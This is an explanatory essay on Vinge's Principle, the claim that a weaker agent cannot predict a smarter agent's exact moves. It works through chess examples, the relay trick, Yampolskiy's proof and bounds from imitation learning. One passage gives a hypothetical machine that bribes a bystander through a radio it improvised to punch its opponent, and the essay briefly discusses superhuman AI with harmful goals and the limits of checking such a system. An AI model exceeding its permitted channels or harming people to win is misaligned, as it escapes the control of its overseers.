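# Why predicting a smarter agent's exact moves would require matching its competence

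## What is the claim about predicting smarter agents, and where does it come from?

Vinge's Principle is the claim that, in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot foresee the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction author who taught mathematics and computer science, but its usual statement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who study the risks of advanced AI cite it as a reason to expect that nobody will be able to predict, step by step, what a machine smarter than its makers will do.

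The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. The engineers who wrote the program could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI safety, describes this as an unavoidable consequence of writing a superhuman chess program, because the programmers give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

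### Agents, policies and playing strength

An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system. A predictor is anyone or anything that tries to say in advance what the agent will do. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation it could meet. A chess player's policy gives a move for every possible position, including positions that never come up in the player's own games. A spectator who correctly guesses one of Deep Blue's moves has therefore learned its policy for only one position, while someone who wants to play in Deep Blue's place needs to know its move in whatever position comes up next.

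Competence is how well an agent's choices achieve its goal in a given domain, judged by results. "Smarter" and "more intelligent" mean roughly this in the literature on Vinge's Principle. A footnote to *What is Vinge's principle?*, an AI safety explainer, defines intelligence as the capacity to choose actions that achieve one's goals "within some or many domains". Deep Blue, for example, was smarter than its engineers only at chess.

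Chess has an unusually good yardstick for competence in the Elo rating, a number that statisticians of the game compute from a player's results. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. The formula doesn't depend on how a player thinks, so it applies to both people and programs.

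Deep Blue chose its moves by tree search. A program of this kind considers each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth, then scores the resulting positions. It works backward from those scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose the program is White and can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions that score +3 and −1 for White. After B, they lead to 0 and +1. Black would answer A with the reply that leaves White at −1, and B with the reply that leaves White at 0, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the best of the four positions. Anyone can do this by eye for two moves with two replies each, but a chess position has about forty legal moves on average, so looking two moves ahead for each side means some 2.5 million positions. Deep Blue's engineers could explain every step of this procedure,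 but they could not carry it out in their heads.

### From a rejection letter to a principle

Vinge came to the idea by failing to write a story. In 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a tale about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. According to his account in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, his younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists first try the device. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the "important" one with a human hero. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought "Bookworm, Run!" and published it in 1966.

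Vinge never wrote the important story, but he once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell gave no reason in those two sentences, and Vinge at first drew a lesson about craft from them. In the passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces, he advises writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to deal with them when they are children, in disguise, or (his own addition) senile. He also thought that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than their own runs into the same difficulty, and that history will too once such intelligences exist.

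Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, developed that thought into a thesis. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and called the event a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers had perhaps felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might think for a thousand years without reaching any human insight. A slow predictor can sometimes compensate by taking longer. The novelist Larry Niven, whom Arbital cites, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the writer months. Extra time helps much less reliably when the other mind thinks better.

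Yudkowsky supplied the chess argument, attributing it to Vinge before adopting a narrower version himself. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted talk about the singularity into three schools and named Vinge as the advocate of the "Event Horizon" school. In its strong form, this school argued that knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least that smart, just as knowing where Deep Blue would move requires playing chess at its level, and that the future after such an intelligence appears is therefore "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky placed himself in a different school, which expected an intelligence explosion, and remarked that the strong claims of the three schools tend to contradict one another. The last step of the Event Horizon argument is weak, because Deep Blue's engineers could predict with some confidence who would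 win even though they could not predict its moves.

Yudkowsky developed this claim in two blog posts in October 2008. *Expected Creative Surprises*, from 24 October, describes playing against a stronger opponent. The weaker player cannot predict the opponent's moves but can predict losing, and each surprising move makes defeat look more certain. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted the next day, adds the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict the turns but is still confident of reaching the airport.

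The Arbital pages give separate names to ideas that had been grouped together. Vinge's Law, in Yudkowsky's phrasing, is that characters in fiction cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Vinge's Principle extends the rule to real agents and their exact moves. Vingean uncertainty is the resulting state of mind, in which an observer is unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the outcome.

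This distinction matters because authors have ways around the Law that predictors lack. An author can plant a useful tool early in the story, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decide that a clever-sounding plan works. Yudkowsky accepts that such devices get more intelligence onto the page than the author put in, up to a point. They all depend on the author's control over the fictional world. Predictors have no such control, so Deep Blue's opponent can't decide that the move they expected was the good one.

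### Three things one can predict about a chess game

"Predicting Deep Blue" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. The hardest is exact prediction, which means naming the next move, such as knight to f3, before Deep Blue makes it. Vinge's Principle rules out only this kind of prediction.

A more modest predictor gives a probability for each move. White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, and a predictor might put 40% on advancing the king's pawn two squares, 35% on doing the same with the queen's pawn, and spread the rest thinly. Someone who knows nothing about openings can put 5% on each of the twenty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that even this forecast is well calibrated, since things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. A weak player can therefore be well calibrated against any opponent, but regularly putting nearly all the probability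 on the right move takes more than calibration.

An observer can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win while being able to predict almost nothing about its moves. Yudkowsky illustrated this difference with a thought experiment in which Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur trying to guess either man's next move can only look for the move that seems best to the amateur, and so makes the same guess for both. The amateur's belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore has no effect on the predicted moves. It does lead the amateur to put more probability on the game ending in a position that Kasparov has won, and a Kasparov loss or a string of draws would be evidence against it.

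A predictor can make the same move forecasts for two opponents and still expect different outcomes against them. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, the predictor assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its own move at random according to those probabilities. The predictor therefore has the same expectations about each move from either player, but it should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

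Suppose that ten times in a game the predictor hesitates between two moves and gives each 50%, unable to see that one of them loses. Deep Blue looks further ahead and avoids the losing move all ten times. RandomBlue in effect flips a coin each time, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding all ten losing moves. The 50% forecasts were equally good for both players, but Deep Blue's choices depend on facts about the position that the predictor could not calculate, while RandomBlue's depend only on the predictor's own guesses. A predictor with unlimited computing power could calculate those facts too, by following every line of play to its end.

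The predictor should also react differently to a surprising move from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move the predictor thought unlikely, then Deep Blue rated that move above every alternative, including the predictor's favorite. The move is most likely stronger than it looked, so the predictor should become more pessimistic about the game. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it probably just picked a bad move by chance, and the predictor should become more optimistic. This reasoning assumes that Deep Blue is the stronger player, since an odd move from a beginner is usually a mistake.

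### What the claim leaves open

Vinge's Principle does not imply that people are helpless before a greater intelligence, as Arbital explicitly notes. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would steer toward winning positions. An observer can sometimes even recognize an effective method without knowing its purpose. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, from which an engineer could infer that its designers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The principle does not determine how much one can predict by reasoning from an agent's goals.

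The principle also doesn't imply that unpredictability is a sign of intelligence. A player who picks legal moves at random is hard to predict move by move too, but a competent opponent can be as sure of beating that player as of losing to a much stronger one.

Vinge's principle does not apply to simple, closed domains. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, so no opponent, however brilliant, can be superhuman at it. Even so, someone who knows the game perfectly can't tell which opening square an opponent will pick, because all nine lead to a draw with correct play. According to *What is Vinge's principle?*, a domain is rich enough for the principle to apply if people keep discovering better strategies in it, or if its known mechanics set no firm bounds on what a player could achieve, as in geopolitics.

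The principle limits how far people can check an AI system more capable than themselves by predicting what it will do. It also applies to AI systems that design their own successors. A designer who approves a smarter successor does so without knowing exactly what it will do, and can at best establish something general, such as that every action it takes will satisfy a certain condition. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

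Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same distinction between predicting moves and predicting outcomes in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title predicts an outcome, and they are far more confident in it than in any account of how it would happen. They include a story of one way it could happen, as an illustration. The chess analogy supports only part of their case. Confidence that Deep Blue will win rests on fixed rules, a known goal and a record of past games. Nobody has such a record for a machine that outdoes people in every domain, so the book also needs separate arguments that the machine would have goals harmful to people and the means to pursue them.

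## Does foreseeing a player's moves mean being able to play as well?

The argument about Deep Blue is that anyone who could predict its moves could make them, and so would play as well. This short version leaves out several assumptions. Written out in full for any predictor and any agent, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In every position of the domain, the predictor can name the move that the agent would make there.
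2. The predictor can name it before its own time to choose runs out.
3. The predictor can make the move it names.
4. The same moves in the same positions bring the same results, whoever makes them.
5. Therefore the predictor can get results at least as good as the agent's.

Let π(s) be the agent's move in position s, f(s) the move the predictor names there, and V the average score a policy earns against some fixed set of opponents. If f(s) = π(s) in every position, then f and π are the same policy, and V(f) = V(π). The predictor has the time and the means to follow f, so the best policy available to it scores at least V(π). It may score more, because someone who knows everything Deep Blue would do may occasionally see something better.

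The conclusion is also only that the predictor can play as well, and a predictor may foresee a better player's moves without wanting to copy them. A commenter on *more on predicting agents*, a forum post about what it takes to predict someone, gives the example of Alice, who favors teamwork, and Bob, who favors independence. Each knows what the other will do but expects to do better by ignoring it, and only trying both strategies would show who is right. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* has a similar example. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. Even if this person foresaw that a cleverer builder would follow the sketch, they might go on using the river. So foresight leads to equal play only if the predictor also trusts the agent's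 judgment above its own. That is easy with Deep Blue, whose results anyone can look up, and harder with a newcomer.

### What follows for the weaker player

Vinge's Principle relies on the contrapositive. If the predictor cannot get results as good as the agent's, at least one of the four premises is false. Suppose an amateur would lose to Deep Blue at any speed of play. The amateur can physically make the same moves as Deep Blue, and those moves would score the same for either player. So there must be at least one position in which the amateur predicts the wrong move or cannot predict one in time.

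The contrapositive guarantees only that a weaker player will mispredict the stronger player's move in at least one position. An amateur who predicted Deep Blue's first thirty moves correctly and then missed the only move that stops checkmate would satisfy it. The argument also shows that some of the errors must occur in positions that actually come up and must worsen the amateur's results, since naming a different but equally good move would leave the score unchanged. The four premises don't establish how often a weaker player goes wrong, which depends on real players.

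Failing to predict an agent's moves also doesn't show that the agent is more competent, even if it never moves at random. Arbital describes an AI that searches a set of options that people handle badly. Its strategies could constantly surprise people even if it were less competent than they are overall.

### Clocks, bodies and keys

Suppose an analyst can always work out Deep Blue's move but needs a week to do it. Under a common tournament rule, each player has two hours for the first forty moves, an average of three minutes a move, so the analyst would run out of time before making a move. In a game by mail with no deadline, the analyst would play exactly as well as Deep Blue. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry about Vinge's Principle pointed out that a person could in theory do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and concluded that the principle applies to Deep Blue only if there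 are time constraints. That seems right, and it means that being unable to predict a move in three minutes is different from being unable to predict it at all.

A predictor can also be quick enough but unable to perform the actions it foresees. A coach who has trained a sprinter for years may foresee her time over 100 meters to within a tenth of a second, yet be unable to run that fast. Even if the coach could also foresee the length and angle of every stride, carrying out those movements would still take the sprinter's muscles.

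A bank clerk may know that the manager will open the safe at nine o'clock, and exactly how, without being able to open it. This differs slightly from the coach's case. Turning a key takes no special strength or skill, so the clerk could open the safe too if the manager lent the key, but the coach couldn't match the player by borrowing something.

In both cases the weaker party can foresee the stronger one perfectly without contradiction, because the stronger party's advantage does not come from choosing better. The argument covers only competence at choosing actions that serve a goal. Chess isolates this kind of advantage almost perfectly, since both sides start with equal pieces and every legal move is equally easy to make. Outside board games, a capable agent usually has several kinds of advantage at once. If an AI system with a great deal of money outbid a rival for a company, the rival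 might have foreseen the exact offer and still been unable to match it. The rival's correct prediction would not be evidence that it was at least as smart as the system.

The remaining assumption, that the same moves bring the same results, fails when people react to who is acting. When the head of a central bank announces that interest rates will rise, markets move. A journalist who correctly predicted the announcement could say the same words an hour earlier with no effect. Even in chess, a grandmaster who knows that the opponent is a beginner may take risks he would avoid against a peer, so a beginner who played a master's moves could face different replies and get a different score. Playing anonymously would remove this difference.

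### The other side of the board

A player who can predict Deep Blue's replies doesn't necessarily know what Deep Blue would play in the player's own position. Arbital's version of the argument requires the second kind of knowledge, of what Deep Blue "would do in your shoes". Predicting the replies would still help. A player who knew Deep Blue's reply to each move could look two moves ahead for each side by considering 40 × 40 = 1,600 lines instead of some 2.5 million. But the player would still have to judge the positions at the end of those lines, and a beginner may judge them badly.

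Chess has a symmetry that partly closes this gap. Swapping the colors of all the pieces and reflecting the board top to bottom turns a position with White to move into an equivalent position with Black to move. Someone who could name Deep Blue's move as Black in every possible position could therefore find its move as White by reflecting the position, finding Deep Blue's move there, and reflecting that move back. This assumes that Deep Blue plays the same way in both versions, which its library of prepared openings may prevent. Most contests have no such symmetry. For example, a goalkeeper who foresees where every penalty kick will go can stop the ones within reach, but may still be unable to take a good penalty.

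Knowing one game differs from knowing a policy in a similar way. Suppose someone receives a complete and correct list of the moves in the next day's game between Deep Blue and Kasparov. This person can predict every move, but the list gives Deep Blue's choice in perhaps forty positions. If they play Deep Blue's side against somebody else the following week, the list helps only until the new opponent departs from Kasparov's moves, which could happen on the first turn. It would last a whole game only against an opponent who repeated Kasparov's moves, such as a program that always answers in the same way. So a weak player can foresee an entire game by a strong one, through a leak or luck, without becoming any stronger.

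The meaning of "every position" also depends on what the domain includes. A competent tic-tac-toe player is safe from a brilliant machine only while the machine can do nothing but mark squares. Arbital gives the example of a machine that could switch its transistors to act as a radio transmitter, reach the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Someone who had mastered tic-tac-toe would not have foreseen that. The premise has to cover everything the agent can do, and nobody can list every position for a machine connected to the outside world.

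### Playing by relay

An old trick satisfies the premises without prediction in the ordinary sense. A novice plays two masters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. The novice copies the first master's opening move against the second, plays the second master's reply against the first, and continues this way, so the masters are in effect playing each other. The novice either wins one game and loses the other or draws both, and so always scores one point out of two.

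*Information, Processes and Games* (2016) describes a version in which Kasparov plays at both boards and the novice claims a win against him as soon as either game is decisive. The same method works for a wide class of two-player games, since the novice only needs to know how to copy a move.

The British illusionist Derren Brown performed the trick on television against nine British chess experts, four of them grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *The magical chess experiment*, Brown had a low opinion of his own chess, but he won four games, drew two and lost three, and two of his wins were against grandmasters. He paired eight of the players in his head and passed their moves between them, which took a good memory but no chess talent. Each pair of games gave him exactly one point, whatever the players did, so the four pairs gave him four points. He scored five, so he must have beaten the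 ninth player, who had no partner. By the Elo formula, five points from nine games is a performance about 39 points above his opponents' average rating.

On each of the eight paired boards, Brown knew what a strong player would do in his seat before he had to move, and he had the time and ability to make that move. The argument's conclusion also held, since he got a strong player's results. He had a strong player's choice in whatever position came up, but only as long as another strong player was sitting in the same position. If one player in a pair had left, Brown's play on the other board would have dropped to his own level at once.

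The same limit appears when the novice plays Kasparov on three boards, with Black on one and White on two. The novice can copy Kasparov's opening move onto both of the other boards, but if Kasparov answers it in two different ways, the novice can send only one answer back. The novice then has no moves to copy in the other game and has to play it alone.

The trick also requires the novice to copy the masters' moves without changing them. In the 1920s, two players conspired to use it against Alexander Alekhine, a future world champion, each playing on one of the boards. According to *Information, Processes and Games*, one of them saw what looked like a chance to beat Alekhine himself, stopped copying and fell into a trap. Like Bob, he could see the stronger player's move but chose his own.

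### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has presented the argument as a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses "unpredictability" for people's inability to foresee "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. He proves it for superintelligent systems by assuming the opposite:

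1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" means getting every decision right, and then it rules out only a flawless predictor. A person who predicts most decisions correctly cannot make all the same decisions, so no contradiction follows. Yampolskiy's definition fits the flawless reading, and he accepts that people may still do better than random guessing. However, he also suggests estimating an observer's surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the two parties. The proof cannot support this rule, because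 a single wrong prediction avoids the contradiction whether the gap in intelligence is small or vast.

Being able to predict a machine's decisions also doesn't guarantee the time, access or position needed to make them. A person who took a century to work out a machine's decisions would count as predicting them accurately, but would be no match for it. Another problem with the definition is that it compares the superintelligence with one person at a time. A team, or a person with a computer, could predict its decisions without any single member being as smart as it is.

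The weakest step in Yampolskiy's proof is the one from "the same decisions" to "as smart". Brown made the same decisions as a chess expert on each of eight boards, but nobody would call him as smart as those experts at chess in the usual sense of the words. The four premises show only that the results are equal. To conclude that intelligence is also equal, Yampolskiy needs a definition on which equal results are enough, and his proof doesn't include one.

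Yampolskiy himself co-wrote the clearest published criticism of this gap. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed several dozen such theorems and recorded whether each had been proved. They marked the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable as not rigorous, with the query "definition of superhuman?" They explain that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They leave open how much predictability, short of perfection, would be sufficient. They also class the result among the limits on induction, which is learning a general rule from a finite number of observations. That classification is odd, because the 2019 proof doesn't depend on how much the predictor has observed, and an observer with unlimited records of the machine's behavior would run into the same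 contradiction.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This needs the extra assumption that safety requires foreseeing every action. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay written for a contest on the future of AI, are just as worried about prediction but reject that assumption. They argue that having to predict every output of a system would defeat the purpose of building it, and that people instead need to know whether its behavior tends to lead to acceptable outcomes. That is a much weaker kind of foresight, and a proof that exact decisions can't be predicted doesn't rule it out.

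### Results or process?

Competence can mean getting good results, or it can mean the kind of thinking that produces them. On the first meaning, the argument's central inference is nearly a tautology. Two players who make the same moves in every position have the same policy, and one policy can't have two different average scores against the same opponents. The argument's substance is all in its conditions about time, means and seat. The argument then serves as a consistency check, showing that an engineer can't both know a program's every move in advance and lose to it at chess under equal conditions.

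On this reading there can be no counterexamples. Brown seems to be a weak player who makes a strong player's moves, but he and the expert he copies get strong results together, so the pair counts as competent. The same applies to a person using a computer that forecasts Deep Blue, which is presumably why Arbital adds "without machine aid".

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey instead defines intelligence by process, as a system's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Following a perfect forecast of someone else's decisions requires no adaptation, so it shows no intelligence in this sense. By the survey's own definition, then, the 2019 proof's inference that the predictor is "as smart" as the agent fails. The claim that only an equally good thinker can foresee a thinker's moves is no longer true by definition, and Brown's relay refutes its simplest version.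 Defending the claim requires excluding predictors with access to the agent, a copy of it or anyone as good, and then claiming that no other shortcut exists.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold a similar view, that intelligence and predictability trade off against each other, but they admit they have no proof. They set aside the obvious exception, a "stupid but complex" predictor that does more computing than the agent without being intelligent, as "purely stipulative". Such predictors do exist in small enough domains, though. Computers have built tables of the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and a beginner who consults them will never spoil a winning endgame, even though a lookup involves no thinking. A similar table for the whole game would be too large to build, since it would need more than 10^40 entries.

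A third option, proposed in *more on predicting agents*, is to define relative intelligence as the ability to predict. In its model, an agent's action is a polynomial function of its situation, and a predictor can use polynomials only up to some degree. If the agent responds to situation x with the action x², its actions in the first three situations are 1, 4 and 9. A predictor limited to straight lines that has seen 1 and 4 will expect 7 next. One that can handle squares needs three observations to identify the rule, and will then never be wrong. The more capable modeler can predict the simpler one but not the other way round, so Vinge's Principle becomes true by definition. However, the model doesn't include whether the agent's actions do it any good, and a commenter points out that on this definition nothing is smarter than a true random number generator.

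Whether Deep Blue is an example of the principle also depends on which meaning one chooses. The reader who thought of doing its calculations on paper doubted that it was more intelligent than people, since it mainly searches faster, and AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, had to train on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. If intelligence is a matter of how efficiently a mind learns and thinks, the reader has a point, and the principle doesn't apply to Deep Blue, though its engineers still couldn't have predicted its next move. For people who worry about advanced AI, results probably matter most. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* aims to find which cognitive thresholds lead to which real-world abilities, and a machine that outplays its makers by brute calculation has the ability whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

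## How much of a stronger player's play can a weaker one foresee?

A predictor that would score worse than the agent must mispredict some of the agent's moves, but not necessarily many. The gap between their scores sets a minimum error rate, which in a forty-move chess game is roughly one move in a hundred, even when the agent is much stronger.

### The fewest errors that fit the scores

Suppose a predictor names each of the agent's moves before the agent makes it. The predictor then plays the same opponent in the agent's place, making in every position the move it would have predicted. The two games are identical until the first wrong forecast, so if there is none, they end in the same result. If the opponent plays partly at random, we can imagine that it rolls the same dice in both games, which doesn't change the average score of either the agent or the predictor.

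The agent's average can therefore exceed the predictor's only because of games with at least one wrong forecast. The most that any such game can contribute is 1 point, when the agent wins and the predictor loses. Let ε be the share of moves that the predictor gets wrong, and H the number of moves the agent makes in a game. As before, V(π) is the agent's average score and V(f) is the average score of a player who follows the forecasts. Then

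V(π) − V(f) ≤ share of games with a wrong forecast ≤ average number of wrong forecasts per game = εH.

The second inequality holds because a game with three wrong forecasts counts once in the share and three times in the average.

If an agent scores 0.9 against some set of opponents, and a predictor scores 0.5 against the same opponents by playing its own forecasts, the Elo formula puts them 382 points apart. That is roughly the distance between the world's highest-rated player and an ordinary international master. Because their scores differ by 0.4, the predictor must make at least 0.4 errors per game on average. If games last forty moves, its error rate per move, ε, is at least 0.4/40, or 1%. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that is right on 99% of moves.

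Over a hundred games, such a predictor would correctly predict 3,960 of the agent's 4,000 moves. Its forty errors would fall in forty different games, and each would turn a win into a loss. The agent would score 40 points in those games and the predictor none. Both would score 50 points in the other sixty games, for totals of 90 and 50.

This is an extreme case, because no game can contain more than one error and every error has to be fatal. If each move independently had a 1% chance of being an error, only about 33 games in 100 would contain any, too few to explain the gap. With independent errors, the rate would have to be at least 1.3%. Real players also make harmless errors, so their rates will be higher still, but this argument doesn't establish how much higher.

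The minimum error rate also levels off as the agent gets stronger. No score can exceed 1, so against opponents with whom the predictor breaks even, the gap can't exceed 0.5 and the minimum can't exceed 0.5/40, or 1.25%. Replacing Deep Blue with a modern program hundreds of rating points stronger would hardly change it.

The minimum rate of wrong forecasts is even lower for longer tasks. If an agent takes 10,000 actions to finish a job and succeeds 90% of the time, while someone acting on forecasts of its actions succeeds 50% of the time, one wrong forecast per 25,000 actions could account for the difference. An observer could therefore foresee nearly every step of most jobs and still be unable to do the work as reliably.

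### When no single move is decisive

The 1% figure is based on the assumption that one wrong move can lose a won game. In many activities a single mistake does little harm, so the predictor would have to make more of them to fail.

The loss from a predictor's move in a given position is the average result if the agent plays the rest of the game, minus the average result if the predictor makes that one move and the agent plays everything after it. The loss is zero whenever the predictor picks the agent's own move.

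The forty-move game can be played in forty-one versions. In the first, the agent makes all forty moves and scores 0.9. In each later version, the predictor makes one more of the opening moves before the agent takes over, until the predictor makes all forty and scores 0.5. Neighboring versions differ only in who makes one particular move, so the drop in score between them is the average amount lost when the predictor makes that move. The forty drops add up to 0.4. If no wrong move lowers the score by more than 0.05, the predictor must make at least 0.4/0.05 = 8 wrong moves per game on average, so it can be right on at most 80% of the moves.

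The general statement behind this is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for comparing any two policies. In the notation used here,

V(π) − V(f) = average, over games that f plays, of the summed costs of f's moves.

Kakade and Langford worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. Their version gives less weight to later rewards, an adjustment that a game of fixed length doesn't need.

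The phrase "over games that f plays" matters because of a mismatch that Kakade and Langford pointed out. A program can find little to improve in the positions it usually reaches and still be far from the best policy, because the best policy reaches other positions. The same mismatch affects anyone who tests forecasts against the agent's recorded games. In a recorded game the agent always makes the next move, so a spectator who guesses wrong still makes the next guess from a position the agent reached, whereas a predictor playing its own game has to continue from the position its error produced.

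So the eight errors are errors in the predictor's own games, and it could make far fewer when forecasting the agent's moves as a spectator. Suppose that in forty games out of a hundred the predictor gets the first move wrong, which lowers its expected score by 0.05. This takes it into unfamiliar positions, where it makes nineteen more errors of the same size and turns a certain win into a loss. It has then made 800 errors in a hundred games, or eight per game. But if it watches the agent play and forecasts every move correctly except those forty first moves, it is right 99% of the time, even though it would lose forty games that the agent wins if it played them itself.

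The lemma sets a minimum on how much players disagree, but no maximum. Two equally good players may constantly choose different moves if those moves have equal value. The move-matching rate, the share of positions in which a predictor names the move actually played, is therefore a poor guide to strength, whether the rate is high or low.

### Learning an expert's moves by watching

Researchers in imitation learning train programs to copy an expert from records of the expert's behavior. They use the same arithmetic in reverse, to estimate how much worse than the expert a program will perform given how often it mispredicts the expert's action. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation and counts any other action as wrong. The finished program then takes whatever action it predicts the expert would take.

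Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned program's errors compound, so the bound on its loss grows with the square of the horizon, the number of decisions in the task. In a forty-step task where each step can earn a point, a program that errs 1% of the time has about a 1% chance of making its first error at any given step, and that error may lose it every point still to come. Its expected loss is therefore at most 0.01 × 40 × 40 = 16 points. The bound for chess has no square because a game is worth one point however long it lasts. As a share of the points available, though, the two bounds are the same, since 16 out of 40 is again 0.4.

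Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the bound in a form that covers both: up to a constant factor, it is the total reward at stake times the horizon times the error rate. They also report that Ross and Bagnell proved the bound tight using a process with only three states, so its pessimism is not due to a loose proof. A single mistake can forfeit all the remaining reward, just as a driver who goes off a cliff road at one bend gets no benefit from knowing how the expert would have taken the next thirty.

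Mistakes are easier to recover from on most roads. Foster and colleagues use a quantity called the recoverability parameter, which is the largest loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It corresponds to the 0.05 in the chess example. A program can benefit from a low value if it practices the task itself and the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached. The bound on its loss then depends on the recoverability parameter, whereas the bound for a cloned program depends on the whole reward. Watching the expert's own games doesn't provide this practice, because an expert seldom gets into the kinds of trouble a beginner needs to learn to escape.

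The 2024 paper's main result, on how many recorded games a learner needs, is more encouraging than the older theory. That theory limits the error rate per move to the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, divided by the number of recorded games, and then multiplies by the horizon. Foster and colleagues trained the learner to put as much probability as possible on the expert's actual actions, and they analyzed whole games at a time. If the expert never randomizes and the learner applies one policy throughout the task, the bound no longer includes the horizon.

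With a million candidate policies and a thousand recorded games, the logarithm of the number of policies divided by the number of games is about 0.014. Ignoring constant factors, the newer analysis guarantees that a chess learner will score within 0.014 of the expert. The older analysis gives a margin forty times as wide, about 0.55, which guarantees very little when scores run from 0 to 1. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, a longer task did not make the imitator fall further behind its expert. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

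This doesn't give weak players a way around Vinge's Principle. The main guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from, so it covers only learners that could in principle play exactly as the expert does. A weaker player may not be able to. If no policy the player can compute in three minutes matches Deep Blue's, seeing a thousand more of Deep Blue's games won't change that. We would need experiments to find out how closely a neural network trained on an engine's games can match the engine.

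### The moves that anyone can foresee

A high move-matching rate is easier to reach than it sounds, because many of a strong player's moves take no skill to find. A player in check may have only one legal move, which anyone who knows the rules can find. If one side captures a queen with its own queen, the other side almost always recaptures, since otherwise it would be a queen behind. Many games also begin with a sequence that both players have memorized, and a spectator can use the same opening book to predict the moves, although the book usually offers more than one continuation.

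Players of every level get these moves right, so predicting them correctly raises a predictor's score without bringing its playing strength any closer to the agent's. Suppose that 16 of the agent's 40 moves are this easy and that the predictor never misses one. In the example with a maximum loss of 0.05, all eight errors must then fall among the other 24 moves, so a predictor that is right 80% of the time overall is wrong on a third of the moves that require any thought.

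In solved games, where people know the best play, the easy moves can make up nearly the whole game. In tic-tac-toe, the center is the only reply to a corner opening that doesn't lose against correct play. A ten-year-old who knows this can predict a perfect machine's reply to a corner opening, though not the machine's own opening.

The endgame tables described earlier extend this to chess positions with few pieces. A spectator who consults the tables can see which moves preserve a win. If only one does, the spectator can be confident that a strong engine will play it. If five do, the tables don't show which one the engine will choose. It may take the quickest mate or make ten unnecessary king moves first, since a win counts the same either way. A spectator with tables is as good as any engine in these endings, so the argument from copying no longer applies. Any difficulty in predicting the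 move arises because several moves win and the engine's goal doesn't favor one over another.

### How few moves decide a game

If most of a strong player's moves are easy to find, a weaker player may need help with only a handful, and chess cheats seem to rely on this. According to Nautilus' *The Chess Cheat in the 21st Century*, the best move is often fairly obvious to an excellent player, who could beat a competitor by consulting a computer at only one or two key points. The article gives no measurements, and its claim is about players who are already excellent.

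Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the effect using only chess programs. Two copies of the engine Stockfish played each other at a setting of 1500 Elo, the level of a human past the beginner stage. A third copy, set to its maximum of 3190 and stronger than the world champion, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Each average below comes from a million games. With no help, White scored 0.515 on average.

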